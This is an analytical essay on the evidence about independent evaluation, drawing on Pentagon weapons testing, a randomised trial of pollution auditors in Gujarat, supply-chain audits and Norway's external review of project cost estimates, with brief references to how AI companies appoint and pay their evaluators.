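The office was judging a criticism of itself and stood to gain from the answer. Inside Defense, a trade publication, noted in 2014 that the findings could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The reviewers also had to use judgement in deciding what had caused each delay. In 2011 the office listed one programme as delayed by testing alone, an Army command system called FBCB2. Its test started a year late because the unit due to carry it out had been sent overseas. By 2014 the office recorded a two-year delay for the same programme and had added a second cause, so the table shows no programme delayed by testing alone in that year.

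A bigger weakness is that the 2014 review covered only late programmes. The office started with the 320 programmes it oversaw and excluded those delayed by less than six months. Testers may have found just as many faults in the programmes that finished on time. If so, the faults that testing exposed wouldn't explain why only some programmes were late.

The office also analysed how long the delays lasted and found no significant link with trouble in running tests, though that doesn't rule out an effect. It claimed that faults exposed by testing significantly lengthened delays, but the p-values (the chance of a link at least this strong appearing if none existed) missed its own threshold of 0.10. They were 0.11 for faults that emerged in operational tests and above 0.30 for those that emerged in earlier development tests. The clearest link was with manufacturing, software and integration problems,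 with a p-value of 0.001.

Even if the counts are right, the distinction between testing and fixing doesn't fully answer the critics. A fault usually takes longer to fix late in development, when engineers have settled the design. If a closer relationship between testers and builders would have exposed it two years earlier, the delay is partly due to how the Pentagon organises testing. But the alternative may be that nobody finds the fault until troops use the weapon in combat.

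The history of Spider, a remotely controlled anti-personnel munition, supports arguments both for and against separate testing. According to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018), the developers' tests concentrated on technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate the weapon. When soldiers tried it in operational tests, they couldn't operate and sustain it. The Army changed the software and training, and Spider passed in November 2012, seven years behind schedule. The independent testers found a serious fault, but the Army might have avoided much of the delay if soldiers had tried the design sooner. In December 2025 GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a programme and test repeatedly as the design develops. Either change could make faults cheaper to fix without making the testers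 less independent.

Some of the delays also mattered less than they seem to. The office often measured them by the date the Pentagon approved full production. That approval came more than seven years late for the MQ-9 Reaper drone, but the delay didn't affect deliveries. Approval for the Patriot PAC-3 missile came at least 15 years late, but the Army kept buying missiles throughout.

Evidence from outside the test office also suggests that it rarely caused serious delay. The Pentagon's acquisition office, which manages weapons purchases and so has the opposite incentive, ran its own study in 2011. Gilmore reports that the study's interviews with senior officials produced no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or time. CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise found that oversight by the Office of the Secretary of Defense takes time but doesn't appreciably slow major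 programmes.

For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the military services, which had reason to complain, to name programmes that had serious disputes with the test office. They named 42 of the 454 that the office had overseen since 2010. GAO then studied ten of the most serious disputes and found considerable effects on cost or schedule in three. Two of these, over the F-35 fighter and a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer, involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. Service officials thought some of the tests went further than necessary, but GAO judged that the test office had raised valid concerns in all ten cases. Independent testing can therefore be very expensive in particular cases, but it doesn't seem to be a major reason American weapons programmes run late.

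### The 2025 staff cut

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that some of the office's functions were redundant and affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly. He ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expected to save $300 million a year. The memo cited an internal review, but in *Warren to Hegseth* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had reportedly refused to give Congress any study that justified the cut.

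GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to ensure adequate testing.

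GAO examined whether the office could still do its job, so its report doesn't show whether weapons programmes sped up. Congress had asked the test office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says the office missed the deadline and still hadn't delivered the report in May 2026. A fair comparison will take years, because a programme that reaches production sooner may later need expensive repairs to faults that a test would have exposed. The comparison will also have to allow for differences between the programmes the office stopped overseeing and those it kept.

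## The case that appointment and pay matter more than separation

An evaluator from outside the builder's organisation still depends on whoever hires them. If the builder hires them, they may lose the next contract after an unwelcome report. People who stress appointment and pay think this dependence can cancel most of the benefit of being an outsider. An outsider may even be easier to pressure than an employee, since a company that dislikes a contractor's findings can let the contract lapse.

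An example with invented figures shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from each of 15 factories and expects to keep them all for two more years. Reporting a violation at one factory loses that client, which costs the auditor 20. Hiding the violation costs nothing unless the regulator finds out, in which case the auditor loses its licence and all 15 clients, worth 300. If c is the chance of discovery, the auditor gains by hiding the violation whenever

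20 > 300c

which means that c must be below about 7 per cent. Other factories may also avoid an auditor with a reputation for strictness. If the honest report drives away two more clients, lying pays as long as c is below 20 per cent.

If someone other than the factory chooses the auditor, the auditor no longer loses business by reporting honestly. But the auditor can still save money by making up readings instead of taking them, and the factory can still offer a bribe. A remedy therefore has to change how auditors get their work and also let someone check that they did it.

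### Audits that factories bought for themselves

The best evidence on this view comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat's High Court had introduced compulsory audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Every year, factories in highly polluting industries had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

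The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. Each team needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the certificate of any auditor who filed false reports. These auditors would probably have rated well for technical independence on IEEE's scale, but the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

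Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored the results, but they lost.

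### How the trial changed the auditors' incentives

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system, while the other 240, the control group, kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the reform, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew these "backchecks" would happen but not where or when.

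In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure misreporting by auditors in the control group, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at some control plants near the end of the second year. The results did not affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers ran a separate survey of emissions in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. Including them was important because roughly three in ten plants failed to file an audit in any given year, and the dirtiest may have had the most reason not to.

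### Readings just below the limit

In the control group's audits, suspiciously many readings for particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases) fell just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Seventy-three per cent of the audit readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 per cent exceeded it. In the backchecks, 19 per cent of readings fell in that band and 59 per cent exceeded the limit.

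The audit readings bunched below the limit but the backchecks didn't, which suggests false reporting. If plants had done just enough to comply, or officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the backchecks would have bunched in the same place. The backchecks also found more very clean readings than the audits did. Auditors who wanted only to make their clients look good would have had no reason to hide those, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

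| | Control group | Reformed group |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The last row shows false compliance, which is the share of audit readings within the limit minus the share of backchecks within it. The reform cut it by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 16 to 31 points). Adjusting for the plants that didn't file audits reduces the estimate to 19 points.

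Some audit firms worked at both reformed and control plants at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at the reformed plants. Staff and training can't easily explain this difference, and neither can extra income, which a firm could have spent on better work at both kinds of plant. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with backchecks, the difference was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12), partly because they had far fewer readings to compare.

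Much of the auditors' bias in Gujarat disappeared when their incentives changed, so a good deal of it was probably a business decision. This is some evidence against an earlier claim by Max Bazerman and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

More honest reports are an output in the sense used earlier, while the outcome is pollution. The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that reports became more honest. In the final survey, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at reformed plants than at control plants. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true reduction could be substantial or close to zero.

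A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 0.5 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.14 standard deviations. When they capped the top 1 per cent, it shrank to 0.11, with a confidence interval that starts almost exactly at zero. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty. That seems reasonable, but the size of the effect still depends on a handful of factories. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The estimate for air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance.

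The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Many plants were so far above the limit that they could pollute less and still exceed it. One common test measures how much oxygen wastewater will use up in a river. Among plants that discharged without further treatment, the average was 191 milligrams per litre and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on this test would be about 43 milligrams, which would leave the average plant at nearly five times the limit.

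The dirtiest plants seem to have made almost all of the reductions, perhaps because they had the most to fear from a truthful audit. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. It did so in over 70 per cent of cases when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

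Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant, though they call these figures far from definitive. According to 3ie, which helped fund the trial, the regulator was changing its rules in response to the findings.

### Outsiders compared with outsiders

The trial compared outside auditors under two sets of incentives and had no group of plants whose own employees measured the pollution. It shows that hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee honest reports, but it can't show whether the control group's auditors were any better than employees would have been. Those auditors reported about 16 per cent of readings as over the limit, compared with 44 per cent in the backchecks. Employees might have reported fewer violations than the auditors did.

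Supporters of separation can also cite this result. The reform took control of the auditors' appointment and pay away from the plant, which gave them managerial and financial independence as well as technical independence. On that reading, the original system failed because the separation was incomplete. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice. A builder that hires an outside firm but controls its appointment and fee, as some AI companies do with their evaluators, is using the same arrangement as the control group.

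The task also favoured the argument from incentives. Measuring pollution takes honesty and a decent laboratory, and the auditors had a legal limit and a standard procedure. They didn't need an outsider's perspective to notice faults that the plant's managers had overlooked, and a new auditor lost little by not knowing the plant. An evaluator looking for unknown faults in a complicated design needs both that perspective and a good knowledge of the product. Duflo and colleagues accept that knowledge matters more in some other fields, and they suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor has to spend heavily on learning a client's business.

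### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubt that any of the three would work alone. If auditors had received higher fees without backchecks, they could have kept the money and continued to invent readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, backchecks would have had to outweigh the incentive to be known as lenient. The researchers cite a study of hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

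Some evidence bears on the separate parts of the reform, but none of it comes from random assignment. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Since auditors had been reporting too little pollution, this suggests that the bonus made them more accurate. That inference assumes that nothing else changed at the reformed plants then. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently received a surprise backcheck at a control plant became more accurate at other control plants.

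Both clues concern checks on the auditor's work, not who appointed or paid the auditor. A factory might be able to hire and pay its own auditor without much harm if someone else repeated a fifth of the readings and punished false ones. The factory might also look for an auditor willing to risk being caught. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the usual summary, that auditors tell the truth when the company they audit doesn't pay them, overstates the result.

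The effect on pollution also depended on the regulator's power to penalise plants. In the year before the trial, about 10 per cent of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. Without that threat, a plant could have ignored an honest report. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

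### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The plants neither appointed nor paid the government inspectors, so the experiment tested the effect of more independent inspections. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random within that group, but compliance rose only slightly.

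Pollution hardly fell either. An early estimate put the fall at about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for the trial's funder). The extra visits, which raised the average from about two a year to four, did lead the regulator to cite more plants for violations, but a citation was still several steps away from a serious penalty.

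*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, gives a fuller explanation. The plants already had equipment that could cut pollution sharply, and the regulator could impose harsh penalties. But it penalised only the worst polluters, and it was already visiting many of them. The extra inspections found many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. The researchers compare this to a police force that impounds the cars of one in a hundred speeding drivers. If the police take only the cars doing 100 miles an hour, most drivers have little to fear from an extra patrol.

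Before the experiment, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while it might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model of how plants respond, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model because the experiment didn't test extra inspections that the regulator could direct.

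In the two experiments, better audits seem to have cut pollution at the worst plants without bringing many within the limit, while extra inspections moved plants from just above the limit to just below it and did little about the worst. If the regulator already knew which plants were the dirtiest, it isn't obvious why honest audits would have made them cut pollution. One possible answer is that the regulator suspected these plants but had poor evidence of how much they emitted over a year, since each inspection measured emissions for only about half an hour. The experiments also covered different sets of plants, because the one on inspections included many that didn't have to be audited.

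The gap between the two results may also be smaller than it looks. Reforming the auditors' incentives cut pollution by an estimated 0.21 standard deviations and extra inspections by about 0.1, a difference barely larger than the standard error of the first estimate alone. The experiments therefore don't prove that the reform cut pollution more, but they give good reason to doubt that adding independent scrutiny will help much when the people being inspected expect no consequences.

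### Who pays for factory audits

Large retailers and clothing brands often require their suppliers to meet standards on child labour, wages, working hours and safety, and they use private auditors to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

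*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined whether the number of violations recorded in such audits depended on who paid. It used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded about 8 per cent fewer violations, roughly 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

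The comparison is better than most because it uses audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain the result. Short and colleagues also allowed for how many audits a factory had already had and whether the auditors had announced their visit. But the payer wasn't assigned at random, and brands nearly always chose who paid. The researchers' interviews indicated that brands didn't base this choice on a factory's violations or rate of improvement, but brands may still have asked factories to pay at times when conditions were improving for other reasons. The researchers also had no equivalent of a backcheck, so they couldn't tell whether auditors were overlooking violations or there were fewer to find.

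An 8 per cent difference is small compared with the fall of about 80 per cent in false compliance in Gujarat, though the two figures measure different things. One plausible reason is that the brands usually stayed in charge even when the factory paid. They decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a lenient auditor risked annoying the customer that controlled the work. In Gujarat, the plant both chose and paid the auditor. If this explanation is right, the power to choose and replace an evaluator matters more than who pays the fee. In a review of research on other kinds of auditor, summarised by Harvard Business School, Short and Toffel also found that auditors tend to be more lenient when the company they audit pays them directly, when they can sell it other services, or when they face more competition.

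Payment was also only one of several influences on the supply-chain audits. Teams recorded 4 per cent fewer violations when a member had audited the same factory before. This is more consistent with the prediction that outsiders lose their fresh perspective over time than with the prediction that they become more useful as they learn about the product, although a returning auditor may simply have become friendly with the managers. Teams also recorded about 0.14 more violations per audit for each extra course their best-trained member had taken, so four or five courses made about as much difference as a change in who paid.

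## Whether outside review of cost estimates reduces overruns

Since 2000, Norway's government has had private consultants check the cost estimates of its largest projects. The Ministry of Finance chooses the consultants, so the body under review doesn't pick its evaluator, which was also true of the reformed audits in Gujarat. The consultants estimate the cost again before Parliament votes on the money. On large roads, the average overrun fell by about 24 percentage points after the scheme began. It is much less clear that the roads became cheaper or that the consultants caused the fall.

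### How Norway's scheme works

Several big public projects in Norway went far over budget in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1999 a working group from four ministries reported that eight of the 11 projects it had examined had overrun, but its members disagreed about the remedy. Bakke, Knudssøn and Larsen investigated the dispute for the public broadcaster NRK and describe it in *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler* (2014). The Ministry of Finance wanted the same rules for every kind of project, and a reserve for uncertainty on top of each working budget. The other ministries wanted flexible rules and feared that agencies would spend any reserve they got. Most of the organisations that commented sided with these other ministries, but the government adopted the Finance Ministry's plan.

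The scheme first covered projects estimated to cost at least 500 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), about €60 million. *The Norwegian state project model* (Hanssen, 2025) gives the current threshold as NOK 1 billion, or NOK 300 million for computer projects. State-owned companies and state investments in oil are exempt, though some of those companies follow similar rules of their own.

The consultants start work when the agency has nearly finished planning. They receive its management plan, cost estimate and at least two options for contracting out the work. They look for likely problems, make their own cost estimate, and recommend a budget and a way of managing the project that should keep it within that budget. Parliament doesn't have to accept their advice. According to Odeck and colleagues, consultants compete for this work under strict rules, and nobody who has already worked on a project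 may review it.

Agencies and consultants both estimate a range of possible costs. The P50 figure has a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and the P85 figure an 85 per cent chance. Parliament normally sets the budget slightly below P85, because planners subtract the value of features they could drop if money ran short. The agency must work to a lower figure, usually P50, and needs its ministry's consent to spend more. For a road with a P50 of 1,000 million and a P85 of 1,100 million, Parliament would approve slightly less than 1,100 million, but the road's managers would start with 1,000 million.

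Norway's scheme combines an outside estimate with a larger budget and a limit on who can spend the reserve. The larger budget would reduce recorded overruns even if the consultants contributed nothing. The limit on the reserve could reduce actual spending, since managers have to ask before they use it. Norway introduced all three measures at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the outside review.

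### Large roads before and after 2000

Odeck and colleagues compared 18 roads whose costs the road agency estimated between 1993 and 1999 with 22 whose costs it estimated from 2000 onwards. They chose roads big enough to need a review under the new rules, even if they were estimated before those rules existed, and converted all costs to 2012 prices. They measured each road's final cost against its P85 estimate.

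| | Before the scheme (18 roads) | Under the scheme (22 roads) |
|---|---|---|
| Average overrun | +13% | −11% |
| Median overrun | +6.5% | −11% |
| Range | −23% to +71% | −47% to +20% |
| Roads that cost more than the estimate | 13 | 6 |
| Roads that cost less than the estimate | 4 | 15 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.001). But the estimates were too low by 13 per cent on average before the scheme and too high by about as much afterwards, so they got no closer to the final cost.

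Overestimates can also be costly, because the government may set aside money it could have spent elsewhere. The 22 later roads together cost about NOK 3.4 billion less than their P85 estimates, enough to pay for nearly three more roads of the same average cost. The loss is smaller if the ministry holds the reserve and can release it early, which is how the scheme is meant to work.

Odeck and colleagues also checked whether overruns had fallen on smaller roads, which needed no review. If they had, something other than the review would probably explain the improvement.

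| Estimated cost | Average overrun before 2000 | Average overrun from 2000 | Number of roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than NOK 50 million | 10.9% | 11.4% | 578 and 304 |
| NOK 50–100 million | 6.6% | 7.4% | 35 and 31 |
| More than NOK 100 million | 9.4% | −3.8% | 47 and 51 |

Only the largest roads improved, which is the study's best evidence that the review had an effect. However, many roads in that group cost too little to need a review.

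Finally, the study compared the road agency's estimates with the consultants'. Odeck and colleagues expected the agency to be more accurate, because it had estimated many more roads than the consultants, who worked on all kinds of projects. But the 22 roads cost 11 per cent less than the agency's estimates on average and only 3 per cent less than the consultants' (p = 0.07). This is some evidence against the view that outsiders know too little to be useful. It also fits poorly with the argument that builders are optimistic, because the agency's estimates were higher than the outsiders'. Odeck and colleagues suspect that the agency had begun to inflate its figures to avoid overruns.

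### A smaller overrun without a cheaper road

A higher estimate can shrink an overrun without saving any money, as with the tunnel described earlier. A road that costs 100 to build would show an overrun of 13.6 per cent against an estimate of 88, and an underrun of 10.7 per cent against an estimate of 112. These are almost exactly the two averages in the Norwegian study. To show that the scheme made roads cheaper, researchers would need to compare what similar roads cost before and after 2000, for instance per kilometre, allowing for tunnels and bridges.

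The earlier and later estimates probably had different purposes, which would make the comparison unfair. Odeck and colleagues label both sets as P85 figures but don't explain how the agency set the earlier ones. The Finance Ministry's 1999 plan included the two-level system of P50 and P85, so roads from the 1990s can't have had formal P85 budgets under it. Klakegg (2025) dates the road agency's routine use of probability ranges to the mid-1990s in *State of Norwegian Projects*. Odeck describes an estimating method, based on expert judgement, that had not changed since the mid-1980s in *Do cost overruns of road projects improve after reorganization*. Some of the 18 earlier estimates may therefore have been closer to P50.

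Klakegg reports that 94 later projects cost on average 4.4 per cent more than their P50 estimates but 4.8 per cent less than their budgets, so the budgets must have been about 10 per cent higher than P50. If the 18 earlier estimates were all P50 figures, adding 10 per cent to each would have cut the average overrun from 13 per cent to about 3. About 10 of the 24 percentage points by which overruns fell would then come from measuring against budgets instead of P50 estimates, and not from the consultants' work.

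The agency's later estimates were, if anything, too low for their purpose rather than too high. A P85 estimate should normally be higher than the final cost, since it includes a reserve that most projects won't need. The later roads' results had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If costs were normally distributed with that spread, a correct P85 estimate would leave an average underrun of about 18 per cent, but the actual average was 11 per cent.

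Counting the overruns leads to the same conclusion. Six of the 22 roads, or 27 per cent, cost more than their P85 estimates, when only 15 per cent should have. With so few roads, this could be chance, since six or more overruns would happen about one time in ten even if every estimate were right.

The study's definition of an overrun suggests that the consultants' estimates were also P85 figures. If final costs varied as widely around them as around the agency's estimates, about four roads in ten would have cost more than the consultants estimated. The consultants would then have been closer to the final cost but worse at setting a budget with an 85 per cent chance of being enough. If their estimates were closer to P50, an average error of 3 per cent would be very good.

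Outside reviewers in Norway are sometimes more cautious than the agency. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, a study by Norway's defence research institute (FFI), examined reviews from 2019 to 2025 and found that the reviewers consistently judged the uncertainty to be greater than the projects' own staff did. This is what we would expect if builders are optimistic about their own projects. However, the study compares opinions about uncertainty and doesn't establish which side was right.

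### Other changes in Norwegian road building

Overruns also seem to have fallen on large roads that needed no review. Odeck and colleagues don't give separate figures for these roads, but we can estimate them. If the group of roads costing more than NOK 100 million includes all 40 roads from the main comparison, then 29 unreviewed roads remain in each period. Their average overrun must have fallen from about 7 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent, a drop of nearly 6 percentage points, compared with 24 for the larger roads.

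This calculation is rough because the study's figures are not fully consistent. One of the 22 roads in the main comparison cost 47 per cent less than estimated, but the wider group that should contain it has no underrun bigger than 39 per cent. Even so, an extra fall of about 18 points on reviewed roads is stronger evidence for the scheme than the simple comparison over time, because unreviewed large roads shared many of the same conditions. That result would still be misleading if only the reviewed roads had moved to P85 budgets.

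Odeck and colleagues attribute the improvement on unreviewed roads to a spill-over from the scheme. The agency estimated and tendered these roads in the same way as the bigger ones, so staff who had learned to expect scrutiny may have become more careful with both. Small roads followed different procedures, which would explain why they didn't improve. This is plausible, but some other change that affected only large roads would produce the same pattern.

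One possible explanation is the reorganisation of the road agency. Until the late 1990s a single division both ordered roads and built many of them, and the national auditor complained that it had little reason to control costs. The agency first separated the two jobs, then in 2003 turned its construction arm into a company that had to compete with other builders for every contract. Odeck's study of 1,045 roads is mainly about the effect of these reforms. It dates the start of outside review to the same year, 2003, which is three years later than the other study does.

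Large roads finished between 2004 and 2007 cost 7 per cent less than planned on average, compared with 11 per cent more for those finished between 2000 and 2003. Odeck calculated these as shares of final cost, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier percentages. He credits the new competition for much of the improvement but accepts that the outside review probably contributed. Competition could have made the roads cheaper by pushing down builders' prices, whereas the review mainly affected the estimates. The overrun figures don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

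The years just before the change may also have been unusually bad. Large roads finished between 1993 and 1996 had cost only 3 per cent more than planned. Some of the later fall could therefore be a return to normal, as often happens when a government introduces a reform after a run of failures. The missing records for 1997 to 1999 make this hard to check. The national auditor had been pressing the agency about overruns since the late 1980s, and Odeck and colleagues suggest this may explain why Norway's overruns were already low by international standards.

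The later group could also look better than it should because it contains only finished roads. A project in serious trouble tends to take longer, so it is less likely to have a final cost when researchers collect their data. Suppose ten roads start in the same year. Eight finish on time at 10 per cent below budget, and two finish years late at 40 per cent over. A study done before those two open would report an average underrun of 10 per cent, although the average for all ten is zero.

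### Under budget but late

Researchers have since studied many more projects under the scheme, including railways, buildings, computer systems and military equipment. Volden's *The Norwegian governance scheme for major public investment projects* reports that 17 of 78 projects exceeded their budgets, and that the 78 together cost 6 per cent less than budgeted. Welde and Klakegg's *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) reports that about a quarter of 96 projects went over budget.

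A quarter of the 96 projects exceeded their budgets, more than the 15 per cent expected with P85 budgets, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it probably arises because Parliament tends to set budgets slightly below P85. Agencies and consultants may also still underestimate how far costs can rise. Even so, three-quarters of the projects stayed within budget, a better result than most research on large projects has found. This shows that governments can set budgets that projects usually meet, but not how much the outside reviewers contributed.

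If projects cost 4.4 per cent more than P50 and their budgets were about 10 per cent above it, they used a little under half of their reserve on average, despite the fear that agencies would spend all of it. The rule that managers must ask for the money may have helped, but nobody knows how much the same projects would have spent with no reserve.

Projects kept to their schedules less well than to their budgets. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024), by Welde and Engebø, examined 111 projects. On average, they cost 5 per cent less than budgeted but finished ten months late, and only about a third met their targets for both cost and time. Welde and Engebø warn that several large projects still under construction are having trouble with both. Projects may do worse on time than on cost partly because completion dates, unlike budgets, often include no reserve for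 things going wrong. A fairer comparison would measure each project against a completion date it had an 85 per cent chance of meeting.

Those ten months don't include the review itself, which comes before Parliament approves the project. The final review took about 195 days on average, according to a survey by the Norwegian government (2016). Bakke and colleagues found that several agencies thought the system slow and cumbersome, although they accepted the need for some kind of check. The road agency complained in 2012 that its planners had to make up alternative routes just to satisfy the rules.

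The worst delay in the reporters' account was in replacing Norway's ageing Sea King rescue helicopters. Officials began studying a replacement in 1996 and were ready to buy one in 2003. The Finance Ministry then required a new study that met the scheme's rules, and it reached much the same conclusions as the earlier work. By 2014 Norway still hadn't replaced the helicopters, and their maintenance budget for that year was about NOK 500 million, roughly the price of a new one. A delay like this would not show up in a study of cost overruns. However, a single case can't show how often such delays happen, and other disputes between ministries also slowed the purchase.

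The same studies also leave out any money the government saved by not building. By Hanssen's count, 128 projects had gone through an earlier review, which Norway added in 2005 to examine the choice of project, and the government had rejected or shelved 71 of them. It rejected or shelved another 29 of the 237 projects that reached the final review. If the consultants exposed weaknesses in even a few of these, that could be worth more than all the savings on completed projects. But the figures don't give the reasons for these decisions, and Volden observed some years earlier that the Cabinet rejected few projects and usually sided with the agency when the consultants disagreed with it.

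*Construction cost performance under quality-gated framework* (2021) comes closer to testing the review, because it compares roads from before and after the scheme began. Across 110 roads, final costs differed less from the estimates after 2000, with a few exceptions. Like the earlier road study, it can't separate the review's effect from that of everything else that changed at about the same time.

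In *External quality assurance of cost estimates in major public projects*, Berg and Nyhus (2024) studied the scheme's record on cost, with learning as one of their themes. Learning matters because agencies reviewed year after year may get better at estimating, which would make each new review look less useful even if the scheme as a whole had worked. Magnussen and Olsson (2006) found that the gap between the agencies' estimates and the consultants' narrowed steadily after the scheme began. The agencies may have learned to estimate better, but they may also have learned which assumptions the consultants would accept, in which case the two sides would increasingly make the same mistakes.

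Much of this research comes from people with ties to the scheme. The Finance Ministry, which runs it, also funds the Concept research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, with a total of NOK 85 million over 13 years, according to Bakke and colleagues. The programme funded the study of 40 roads, and the programme's leader is one of the study's three authors. In the early years, researchers from the same department also carried out some of the reviews, a few of them after taking on the job of studying the scheme. Under the standards now proposed for AI evaluators, this would count as a conflict of interest. The programme has still published unwelcome results, including evidence that costs often rise before the final review.

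### Costs that rise before the final review

These studies measure overruns against the budget that Parliament approves. By then the Cabinet has usually chosen the project using a much earlier estimate. If that estimate was 100, the approved budget was 140 and the final cost was 135, the project came in almost 4 per cent under budget but cost 35 per cent more than the estimate the Cabinet used.

*Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, 2025) cites a number of studies in which estimated costs grew by tens of per cent during early planning, even after consultants had examined the choice of project. This seriously weakens the claim that outside review leads to better decisions. A late increase in the estimate for a road produces a realistic budget, but by then local politicians expect the road and the agency has spent years planning it, so Parliament may find it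 very hard to reject.

The Finance Ministry tried to fix this in 2017. Each project now gets a formal cost target during planning, and the agency has to log every change that affects the cost. Welde and colleagues examined 20 projects under these rules and interviewed 12 people involved in them. When planning ended, the estimates were on average only 3 per cent above the targets. Most interviewees thought the targets had made agencies more disciplined, though some said that decisions now took longer and that the focus on cost could draw attention away from the project's benefits.

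The agencies seem to have kept to their targets by offsetting cost growth with deliberate cuts and redesigns. In the logs, three-quarters of the changes raised the cost and 18 per cent lowered it. Most of the growth came from working out the details of the project, while the reductions came mainly from decisions to cut or redesign parts of it. A cheaper design saves money, which a higher budget does not, but the agency may also have cut something useful. Welde and colleagues had no data on benefits and no comparison group, and they did not establish how much costs rise between the Cabinet's choice and the day the target is set. The agencies made these savings themselves under a ministry rule, so having a target early enough to redesign the project may have mattered more than having an outside estimator.

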